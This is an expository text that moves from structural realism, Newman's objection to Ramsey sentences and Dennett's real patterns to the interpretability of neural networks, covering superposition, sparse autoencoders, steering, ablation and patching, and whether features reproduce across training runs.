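Fresnel's equation relates angles to brightness, and an instrumentalist can use it too. A structural realist needs to say something more, but without describing the things that the theory is about. Many use a method from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who replaced a theory's theoretical terms with variables. If Θ(T, O) is a theory with theoretical terms T and observational terms O, its Ramsey sentence is

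There is some X such that Θ(X, O).

In Fresnel's case this becomes, roughly, "there is some quantity that oscillates in light, obeys these equations and determines how bright the light is". Either an ether or an electric field could make this true.

However, a Ramsey sentence can be true for reasons that have nothing to do with the original theory. Suppose that somebody proposes this theory of fevers:

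A person has a fever if and only if a germ infects that person.

If "germ" and "infects" are the theoretical terms, the Ramsey sentence is:

There is a kind K of unobservable things and a relation R such that a person has a fever if and only if something of kind K stands in relation R to that person.

Suppose that germs do not exist and fevers have some other cause. In the logic of Ramsey sentences, any collection of things can serve as a kind and any list of pairs as a relation. So K can be the kind whose only member is a particular molecule on the Moon, and R can relate that molecule to each person with a fever and to nobody else. The Ramsey sentence is then true, although the theory is false.

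If the theory also required each sick person to have a different germ, three sick people would require three unobservable things, but three molecules on the Moon would be enough. If the theory implied that everyone with a germ gets a rash, a person with a fever but no rash would make the Ramsey sentence false. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II* (2013) gives the general result that a Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that is correct about everything observable and contains the right number of unobservable things.

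Newman (1928) made the argument in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, a reply to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. It resembles Putnam's model-theoretic argument, which also reinterprets a theory's words so that the theory is true of whatever there is. Russell conceded in a letter that his claim was "either false or trivial", although Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the published letter is missing an important "not". Demopoulos and Friedman revived the objection in 1985 in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*.

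*The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) concludes that a structural realist of this kind is an anti-realist. Van Fraassen already believes that successful theories are correct about observable things, and the structural realist adds only a claim about how many unobservable things there are.

### Replies to Newman

Votsis replies in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that structural claims can be informative even if Newman is right. This is true, since the fever theory's Ramsey sentence could be false if it made predictions about rashes. But nearly all of that information is about observable things, so the reply does not distinguish structural realism from van Fraassen's view.

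A more promising reply is to restrict which relations count. A molecule on the Moon and a fever are not really connected just because they appear on the same arbitrary list. Newman had considered a distinction between real and fictitious relations, but thought that defenders of structuralism would have to settle for a weaker one between "important" and "trivial" relations. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* proposes order in time instead, which does not depend on anyone's judgement of importance. David Lewis's natural properties would also exclude arbitrary lists.

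Structural realists could also keep the ordinary meaning of some terms that apply to unobservable things. If the theory requires a germ to be inside the patient, and "inside" keeps its usual meaning, molecules on the Moon no longer satisfy the theory. A water molecule in the patient's blood still would, so structural realists need to say more about how the germ produces the fever. Each such restriction makes their claim less trivial, but it also means they claim to know more than structure.

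### Structure without objects

Worrall thinks that unobservable things may have natures we cannot know. In 1998 James Ladyman argued for ontic structural realism, the more radical position that structure is all that exists.

Much of the case for Ladyman's view comes from quantum mechanics. If we toss two coins, there are four equally likely results: two heads, two tails, and two ways of getting one of each. The chance of two heads is 1/4. Suppose instead that two photons can each be in state A or state B. In quantum statistics, they have only three possible arrangements (both in A, both in B, or one in each), because swapping the photons does not produce a new one. If these are equally likely, the chance that both are in A is 1/3.

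This suggests that photons are not individuals in the way that coins are. But physicists could also treat them as individuals and add a rule that excludes some arrangements, and no experiment can show which description is correct. Ladyman thinks realists should believe only in the structure that both descriptions share, not in objects whose most basic characteristics physics does not determine.

Critics object that there cannot be relations without things to relate. Some structuralists therefore accept objects but deny that they have any nature apart from their relations. Two electrons can be in a joint state in which their spins are certain to be opposite along any direction, although neither has a definite spin of its own. The properties of separate objects therefore do not determine every physical relation, but the two electrons may still exist.

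Saying that only structure exists does not by itself answer Newman, because the pairing of lunar molecules with feverish people would still count as a structure. Ladyman avoids this by including modal facts, or facts about what would happen in other circumstances. If germs cause fevers, removing the germs would prevent the fevers, but removing the molecules from the Moon would make no difference, so the arbitrary pairing lacks the right modal structure.

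This is the best of the replies, but van Fraassen would reject it because he does not believe there are modal facts in nature. It also brings structural realism closer to Hacking's and Cartwright's views, since an experimenter who sprays electrons on a ball finds out what would happen with and without them.

### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked whether people really have beliefs, or whether talk of beliefs is just a useful way of predicting what they will do. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody will find a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, but physicists have good reason to take it seriously. He proposed that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that uses the pattern and is shorter than listing the data item by item, even if nobody has found that description.

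Dennett's example was an image of 900 dots in ten rows, with five black bars separated by white ones. Sending the image dot by dot takes 900 bits, one per dot. A shorter message would describe the bars and then list the exceptions. Dennett made six such images, and Bedau and Humphreys record their noise levels as 25%, 10%, 25%, 1%, 33% and 50%.

Suppose that describing the bars and the noise level takes 50 bits. Each exception then needs 10 bits to say which of the 900 dots it is. This works well at 1% noise, with 9 exceptions and a total of 140 bits. At 10% there are 90 exceptions, and the message is longer than the original image. A better code uses the fact that exceptions are rare. If p is the proportion of dots that are wrong, the shortest possible code for the exceptions needs on average about

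900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

Adding the 50 bits for the bars gives the following totals.

| Noise | Wrong dots | Bits, listing each one | Bits, best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 140 | 123 |
| 10% | 90 | 950 | 472 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,300 | 780 |
| 33% | 297 | 3,020 | 873 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,550 | 950 |

At 33% noise, describing the image as bars still saves 27 bits, so the pattern is real by Dennett's criterion. At 50% it saves nothing, and the image is no different from random dots. Geometry Matters reproduces a similar test by Tyler Millhouse, who added more and more noise to a 65-kilobyte picture of a checkerboard. The six compressed files took up 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes.

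Dennett requires the system to work for any image, which rules out cheating by giving one image a short name, such as "F". There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible images of 900 dots, so giving each its own name would take names of about 900 bits.

Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. In another of Dennett's examples, Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown uses a complicated pattern that also predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. Both can make money, and Jones may make more because he can place bets faster. Dennett thinks there may be no reason to call one right and the other wrong.

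Dennett then considers the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and any other cell will be off. One arrangement of five cells, called a glider, regains its shape every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. We can predict that after 400 ticks it will have moved 100 cells, unless it hits something, without working out the state of every cell at each tick. No cell moves, and different cells make up the glider at different times, but the pattern is real by Dennett's criterion.

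A hole in a semiconductor is real in the same way, even though it has no fixed set of electrons. The hole's single velocity replaces a list of the velocities of all the electrons.

### A stricter test

Dennett's criterion is generous because it accepts a description that is only one bit shorter than the image, and a saving that small may be luck. Larger savings are much less likely to be accidental. In any fixed general language for descriptions, fewer than one in 500 of all possible images have a description at least ten bits shorter than the image, because there are too few short descriptions. But someone who examines thousands of random images will still find a few that do.

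Ladyman and Don Ross adopted the idea of real patterns in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), as part of a structural realist theory of what exists. According to McAllister, Dennett had already proposed economy of description and projectability as two tests for separating real patterns from spurious ones. A pattern is projectable if it also holds in new data. The bars at 25% noise would correctly predict about 75% of the dots in a continuation of the image, whereas an accidental pattern in random dots would do no better than chance.

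Ladyman and Ross insist on this condition and add that a pattern must not be redundant. Roughly, it must give us information about the world that we could not get more efficiently from another real pattern. They measure efficiency partly by the computation needed to recover the data from a short description. Dennett's joke about the centre of all the socks he has ever lost illustrates redundancy. That point has a precise location, but knowing it helps us predict nothing that we could not already predict from the positions of the socks.

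On this view, electrons, gliders and perhaps beliefs all exist in the same sense. A critic may object that this merely redefines "exist", and that a pattern must be a pattern in something. Ladyman and Ross deny that there has to be a bottom level of things that are not patterns. Whether or not they are right, their projectability condition makes existence claims easier to test, because a pattern that fails on new data was not real.

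### How the three views handle past theories

Entity realism suits the electron, which scientists kept while they replaced most of their equations for how it moves. It suits the ether and caloric less well. A chemist in 1850 could measure the sugar in a solution by passing polarised light through it, and might have said that he was using vibrations of the ether as a tool. Lavoisier and Laplace measured heat by how much ice it melted, which they could describe as moving caloric from a hot body to the ice. Hacking can answer that these scientists were using light and heat, which are real, but only someone who already has a better theory of light and heat can see this.

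Structural realists have an easy answer about the ether, because they never believed in it. They can also explain Sommerfeld's success with the hydrogen atom, since physicists kept his formula after abandoning his orbits. Physicists likewise kept Laplace's formula for the speed of sound after abandoning caloric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even the phlogiston theory got some relations right. Its supporters recognised that burning, breathing and the conversion of metals into calx are the same kind of process, and that smelting ore is the reverse.

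Structural realism is harder to apply to theories that have few equations. Weismann's claim that cells divide their hereditary material unequally was wrong and contained no formula to keep. Structural realism also seems to leave out Perrin's most important discovery. Physicists have greatly revised their equations for what happens inside an atom, but they still believe that atoms exist and that Perrin's values for Avogadro's number were roughly right.

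Dennett's criterion gives a more complicated answer about caloric. Mixing a kilogram of water at 80 °C with a kilogram at 20 °C gives two kilograms at about 50 °C, as if the water contained a fluid that had spread out evenly. This is a real pattern, and engineers still use it, but it breaks down when work turns into heat. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the boring went on, although a cannon should contain only a limited amount of caloric. So there is a pattern in how heat spreads, but there is no fluid, and a realist about patterns should admit that Laplace was wrong to claim there was one.

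Ptolemy's epicycles, the small circles he added to the planets' paths around the Earth, also described the planets' motions much more briefly than a list of positions would. They predicted new positions too, so they pass Dennett's test. Ladyman and Ross can exclude them as redundant because Kepler's ellipses predict the same motions more efficiently. But nobody in Ptolemy's time had thought of those ellipses, so astronomers then could not have known that the epicycles were redundant. Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives therefore applies to patterns as well.

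## What is claimed when a feature is found in a neural network, from 2020

Researchers who look inside neural networks also make existence claims, such as that a language model contains a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. A computer can print every number inside the model, so nothing is hidden in the way atoms were hidden from Perrin. Researchers infer that some pattern in the numbers represents the bridge, and often also that the model uses this pattern to produce its answers.

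A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. Each layer of the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, and the next layer does arithmetic on that list. A neuron is roughly one position in the list. If the list had only two numbers, we could plot an activation as a point on paper. With 4,000 numbers, it is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as two parts of one to one part of another. To find how far an activation extends in a direction, we multiply each number by that neuron's share of the mixture and add the results.

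In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, studying image classifiers, proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions. Some directions are single neurons, such as the neurons in the classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Others combine many neurons. In some models that represent each word as a list of numbers, taking the list for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender.

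### More features than neurons

Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) investigated a possible reason. Networks may store more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap, which they call superposition.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a tiny network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

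The pentagon works because features seldom occur together. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so if one feature is present at strength 1, its two neighbours each read cos 72°, or 0.31, and the other two read cos 144°, or −0.81. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and replaces negative results with zero, only the correct feature remains. But if two features that are not neighbours are both present, each reads only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the subtraction, only the absent feature has a reading above zero. If each feature is independently present a tenth of the time, two or more coincide in only about 8% of cases, so the errors may be worth tolerating.

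A space of 4,000 dimensions has only 4,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A network that uses them must have polysemantic neurons, because each neuron contributes to many directions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies a similar network and describes a middle range in which some features are stored with overlap while others are left out.

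These experiments show that networks can use superposition, but not that language models contain features, because the researchers supplied the features themselves. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results generalise to real networks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that features may also be more complicated than single directions. Researchers have found, for example, that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

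### Rival definitions

Researchers do not agree on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, makes "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". The second, a property that humans understand, excludes properties that networks use but humans do not yet understand, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that helps to predict how proteins fold. The third, which they preferred, is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, since the large network usually does not exist.

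Other researchers compare a network to a computer program and say that features are the program's variables. In practice, many use the word more loosely, for a noticeable property of the input that the model represents and whose representation researchers can alter to change the model's behaviour in a sensible way. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopts a similar test from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, by which part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept appears in the input, and if manipulating that part changes the concept's role in the output.

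Researchers also use "feature" for a single unit of a sparse autoencoder, the tool they most often use to look for features. Under that usage, the tool finds features by definition. It is clearer to call the units latents and ask whether a latent corresponds to a feature of the model. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that even an interpretable unit need not represent anything, let alone be a concept.

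### How a sparse autoencoder works

If directions overlap, looking at neurons one at a time will not reveal them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Given an activation x, an SAE first computes a strength for each latent i:

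fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a direction, wᵢ · x is how far the activation extends along it, and bᵢ is an offset. A latent fires if its strength is above zero. The SAE then rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents' output directions dᵢ in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many activations:

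L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, so it penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second term adds a penalty for every latent that fires, which keeps the number of active latents small, and λ sets the size of this penalty. The second term includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the output direction, because otherwise the SAE could halve every strength and double every dᵢ, rebuilding the same activation with half the penalty.

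The sparsity penalty also makes the latents' values too low. Suppose that an activation consists of one direction at strength a, and that a latent has exactly this direction, with length 1. If f is the latent's value, the SAE minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5, so the latent's value would be 2.5 too low, and the latent would not fire at all if a were below 2.5. Some later SAEs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of latents, k, for each activation.

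Choosing k badly can cause larger errors. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a test on artificial data built from 128 known features. An SAE of this kind recovered 98.4% of the features when k was 20 but only 23.4% when k was 50.

Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 fired on a given token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The training loss doesn't measure what a latent means or what Claude does with an activation afterwards, so researchers have to test both separately.

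### Five claims

"This model has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge" can mean at least five things, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| A latent fires on text about the bridge | Read examples that make it fire |
| It fires on the bridge and little else | Measure specificity and sensitivity |
| Changing it changes the model's behaviour as expected | Steering |
| The model itself uses it in computing | Ablation and patching |
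| It is a basic unit of the model's computation | Compare it with a full account of the algorithm |

The claims in the table become more ambitious from top to bottom, although a latent can pass a later test and fail an earlier one. Most research is about the less ambitious claims. Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey includes studies that mainly apply or compare existing SAEs, and each of these can count in more than one category. Of these studies, 64 describe latents, 55 edit them or build something with them, and only 7 trace how one step of a computation depends on another.

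### What makes a latent fire

Templeton and colleagues found their most famous latent by reading the texts on which it fired most strongly, essentially all of which were about the Golden Gate Bridge. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. When they gave Claude the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several other languages, this was the most active latent.

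Such examples are good evidence that a latent fires on something, but a poor basis for naming the latent. Ronge and colleagues examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model. One latent fired on "coffee" and "espresso" in English and on the equivalent words in German and Japanese. Another, which a language model had labelled "references to coffee", also fired on "coffin", and seems to respond to the letters "coff". A third, labelled as about climate change, fired on more than 96% of all tokens. Even a good average interpretability score may mean little, since SAEs trained on networks with random weights sometimes score about as well.

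Specificity is how often the property is present when the latent fires. To measure it, Templeton and colleagues used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 of the bridge latent's activations. Opus rated all the strong ones as good matches for the label, but some weaker ones were on text about other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time when this latent fires, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

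Both observations can be correct, because the bridge is a rare topic. Suppose one token in 100,000 concerns the bridge, and the latent also fires weakly on one in 10,000 other tokens. Then about ten out of eleven activations are unrelated to the bridge. The same base-rate problem arose for successful theories. Templeton and colleagues reply that strong activations affect the model's behaviour most. That is a reason to care less about the weak ones, but the label still describes only part of what the latent does.

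Sensitivity is how often the latent fires when the property is present. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured it for an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the model Gemma 2 2B. For each latent they collected 15 texts that made it fire, had a language model write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these also made it fire. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

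The new texts did not cause the failures. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the new texts that had failed to trigger a latent to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples. The results may even be too favourable, because the test included only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents sampled and left out those that fired too rarely or often failed on shortened versions of their own examples. Tian and colleagues also found that SAEs with more latents were less sensitive on average.

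One cause of low sensitivity is absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for mathematics and another for algebra. All algebra is mathematics, and training penalizes the SAE for activating both latents, so the algebra latent can come to include the mathematics direction as well. The mathematics latent then does not fire on algebra, even though the information about mathematics is present in the activation.

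### Steering

Researchers steer a model by adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the model's activations as it generates text. Templeton and colleagues set the bridge latent to ten times its highest recorded value, and Claude then generated text saying that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put a steered version online for 24 hours in May 2024. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if a user asked how to spend $10, this version would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

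This was better evidence than the activating examples alone. As *Scaling Monosemanticity* points out, the researchers had interpreted the latent only from texts on which it fired, and then intervened where it was not firing. The effect on the output was therefore similar to a novel prediction. But the latent would hardly ever reach ten times its recorded maximum on ordinary text, and the demonstration did not show how Claude answers questions about the bridge without intervention.

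Steering also works less reliably than this example suggests. Ronge and colleagues gave Llama the words "My favorite drink is", which it continued with a margarita. After they strengthened a coffee latent, it continued with coffee. Other latents behaved less predictably:

| Latent's label | Amount added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 1 | The favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer |
| Tennis | 2 | It changed to tennis |
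| Effects of coffee on health | 5 | The favourite drink became coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 6 | It became hot tea |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | 2, 5 or 10 | The example of a bird changed from a hummingbird to an American robin |

These examples show that a label and one successful demonstration are not enough to predict what a latent will do at a different steering strength. Ronge and colleagues do not offer them as a representative sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how often steering fails.

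Steering does not require an SAE either. Researchers can average a model's activations on texts that have some property, subtract the average for texts that lack it, and use the difference as a direction. In a 2026 benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, this method scored 84.5 at making Llama answer in a chosen language, while a version that used SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

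### Does the model use what we can steer?

Hacking argued that we should believe in electrons because we can use them to affect other things. Steering supports a similar argument for a direction, but pushing a car to start it does not show that cars normally start that way. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example based on work by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues. Suppose that an activation has three numbers and that the model's output is the sum of the second and third:

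| | First number | Second number | Third number | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B after patching | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first number differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for both inputs. Normally, only the third number makes the outputs differ.

Patching means copying part of an activation from one input to another. Suppose a researcher suspects that the model uses the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally, and copies A's component in that direction into B. The component is (1, 1, 0), and B's output changes from 0 to 1, as if the model had been given A. But the third number has not changed. The patch took information from a number that has no effect on the output and put it into one that can affect the output but that the model was not using.

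Ablation, which means removing a component to see whether the output changes, can mislead in the same way. Removing the component (1, 1, 0) from A leaves (1, −1, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. It falls only because the second number becomes −1, a value it does not have for either input, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model needed this direction. Patching the numbers one at a time reveals the mistake, because copying the first or second number alone changes nothing, while copying the third reproduces A's output.

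Ablation can also miss something the model uses. If either of two latents is enough to produce an answer, removing only one has no effect.

Researchers can avoid some of these errors. An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so replacing the activation with the SAE's version removes information as well as changing the chosen latent. It is better to leave the original activation in place and add only the intended change. If h is the original activation, z and z′ are the latents' strengths before and after the edit, and D contains their output directions, the edited activation is

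h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

This isolates the edit, but it does not guarantee that the model would ever produce h′ by itself.

How strongly a latent fires is not a good guide to whether the model uses it. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and found active latents for Bryant, the Los Angeles Lakers, California and capitals. They also estimated each latent's effect on the answer from its connection to the output. Ronge and colleagues report that these estimates matched the results of ablation much better than the latents' activations did. This casts some doubt on the usual practice of naming latents after what makes them fire.

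An intervention's effect can also depend on the prompt. In a 2026 experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues report, researchers intervened on a group of connected components in Gemma 2 2B that help it classify the sentiment of film reviews. The same intervention raised the model's score by 37.19 points with one wording of the prompt and by 2.96 with another. There may have been less room for improvement with the second wording, but a result from one prompt is weak evidence about what the model does in general.

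### Basic units and modular addition

Even if a model uses the information that a latent carries, the latent may not be one of the model's basic units. Suppose that a network represents "red" and "square" as two directions at right angles, each at strength 1. If an SAE has one latent for each, its sparsity penalty for a red square is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single "red square" latent, pointing diagonally between the two directions, reconstructs the same activation at strength √2, so the penalty is proportional to only about 1.41. If the SAE has latents to spare, it can therefore lower its loss by adding the combined latent, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

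The steps of a computation also may not be features in any ordinary sense. The best evidence comes from small networks that do modular addition. They add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. If that number is 113, then 100 + 20 gives 7. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs in this case, so researchers can check them all.

In 2023 Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that such a network represents each number as an angle, like the position of a hand on a clock with 113 marks. Adding the numbers then means adding the angles, and the network's results fit the formula

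cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The researchers confirmed that one layer in effect multiplies these sines and cosines, but they did not establish how it does this with neurons that can only add and scale numbers and replace negative results with zero. In 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues, including Chan, showed that the layer approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing something like one thin rectangle. A hypothesis proposed in the interim, that the layer used the identity xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4 with straight-line approximations to the squares, was wrong.

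The product cos α cos β is easy to understand and correctly describes what the layer achieves, but no neuron calculates it. The neurons calculate rectangles, and a single rectangle corresponds to no property of the input that we would think to name. So researchers could find an interpretable quantity, confirm on every possible input that the layer produces it, and still be wrong about the steps that produce it.

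One could reasonably defend the products as real features at a coarser level of description, much as a hole in a semiconductor is a real pattern in the behaviour of electrons. But this defence gives up the claim that the products are basic. Researchers cannot check every input to a large language model, and they have no complete account of its algorithm to compare with an SAE's latents.

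## Whether different runs and methods find the same features, from 2024

Researchers can at least train a second SAE on the same model and check whether it learns the same latents. If it does not, some of the latents may depend more on the method than on the model.

### One set of data, two sets of axes

A small example shows how a method can influence what it finds. Suppose that every activation has two numbers and is either (1, 0), (0, 1) or, with frequency p, (1, 1). We can describe these activations with the original axes, or with axes turned by 45°, which point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both descriptions are perfectly accurate, but they use coefficients of different sizes. Ignoring minus signs, the coefficients add up as follows:

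| Activation | Original axes | Turned axes |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 |
| (1, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41 + 0 = 1.41 |
| Average | 1 + p | 1.41 |

A sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the original axes only if p is below 0.41. (An SAE's strengths cannot be negative, so it would need a third latent for the opposite direction along one of the turned axes, but the sums would be the same.) Which axes have the lower penalty depends on how often the two properties occur together, not on what the rest of the network does with the two numbers.

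Training can also end at the axes with the higher penalty. For axes turned by an angle θ between 0° and 45°, the average is

(1 + p) cos θ + (1 − p) sin θ

If p is 0.2, the penalty is 1.20 at 0°, rises to 1.44 at about 34° and falls to 1.41 at 45°. Training adjusts the axes in small steps that reduce the loss. If training starts at 20°, it will return to the original axes, but if it starts at 40°, it will stop at 45°, where the penalty is higher than at 0°. A real SAE has thousands of directions to adjust at once, so there are many more places where training can stop.

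### The same data with different seeds

An SAE's training starts from random numbers, which a computer generates from a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only the seed. They trained SAEs with about 33,000 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

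To compare two SAEs, Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one with a latent in the other to maximize the pairs' average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a latent as shared only if matching by input direction and matching by output direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times.

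By this test, two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. They trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

These figures are low if we expect an SAE to produce a list of the model's features, but they are far above chance. In a space of 768 dimensions, even the closest of 30,000 random directions would rarely have a cosine as high as 0.2 with a given direction. But a threshold of 0.7 counts directions as matching even when they are about 45° apart, so the two sets of axes in the small example would count as the same.

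Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of only 0.10, fired on short strings of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that any single SAE probably misses some interpretable features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how reliably each latent reappears. They trained 96 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them. About half were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing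 in at most 5%.

The shares depended on how the SAE limits the number of active latents:

| Type of SAE | Average active latents | Variation reproduced | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty (ReLU) | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Learned threshold for each latent (JumpReLU) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| Fixed number of latents (TopK) | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The most stable type was therefore also the least accurate. Paulo and Belrose likewise found more agreement between SAEs with a sparsity penalty than between TopK SAEs. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, they suggest that TopK SAEs agree less because each keeps only the k strongest latents. A tiny change can then push one latent out and let another in, which may create more places for training to stop.

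When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from ten million to ten billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

### A score for consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing for consistency as a standard test of SAEs, are more optimistic. They propose a score for comparing two dictionaries, A and B, with n latents each:

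PW-MCC(A, B) = the highest possible value of (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

The sum runs over n pairs, each with one direction aᵢ from A and one direction bⱼ from B, and the score uses the pairing that gives the highest value. The name stands for "pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient". A score of 1 means the dictionaries contain the same directions, perhaps in a different order.

TopK SAEs trained on Pythia 160M scored about 0.80. This score isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because it is an average similarity and the 42% is a share of matching latents. If three quarters of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a cosine of 0.2, the score would be 0.80. In the actual results, about one pair in six had a similarity below 0.58. Song and colleagues also used a different part of the model from Paulo and Belrose and half as many latents, and they chose the settings that gave each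 type of SAE its highest score.

The studies' rankings of SAE types are harder to reconcile. In this study, TopK was among the most consistent types, and SAEs with a sparsity penalty did worse, possibly because they contained many latents that seldom fired, which contributed little to the score. Gerasimov and colleagues used a training method that revives unused latents. But the studies differ in several other ways, so nobody can yet say that one type is more consistent in general.

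Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Their argument assumes that every activation is a sum of at most k directions from a fixed list, and that no two different combinations give the same sum. Roughly, if the data contain enough different combinations, any other list that meets these conditions and rebuilds the activations perfectly must contain the same directions, apart from their order and lengths. In artificial data with 16 known directions in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs recovered the directions almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 against the true list, while SAEs with a sparsity penalty scored 0.63.

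This shows that, when the data have the right form, SAEs can find features that exist in them. It does not show that a language model's activations have that form, and SAEs trained on those activations do not reconstruct them perfectly.

The score between runs also depends on the number of latents. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 known directions, its best 80 latents matched the directions with a score of 0.95. Two such SAEs scored only 0.77 against each other, because each had used its spare latents differently. With 80 latents for 800 directions, SAEs scored 0.75 against the directions and 0.60 against each other. A low score between runs can mean that the SAEs have too many latents or too few, and researchers cannot easily tell which because they do not know how many features a language model has.

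In this study, latents that fire often were more consistent. In the TopK SAEs, the rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, and the most frequent ones 0.96. Pairs with similar directions also had similar meanings. A language model compared descriptions of the paired latents and gave the most similar group an average of 8.3 out of 10, and the least similar group 1.7.

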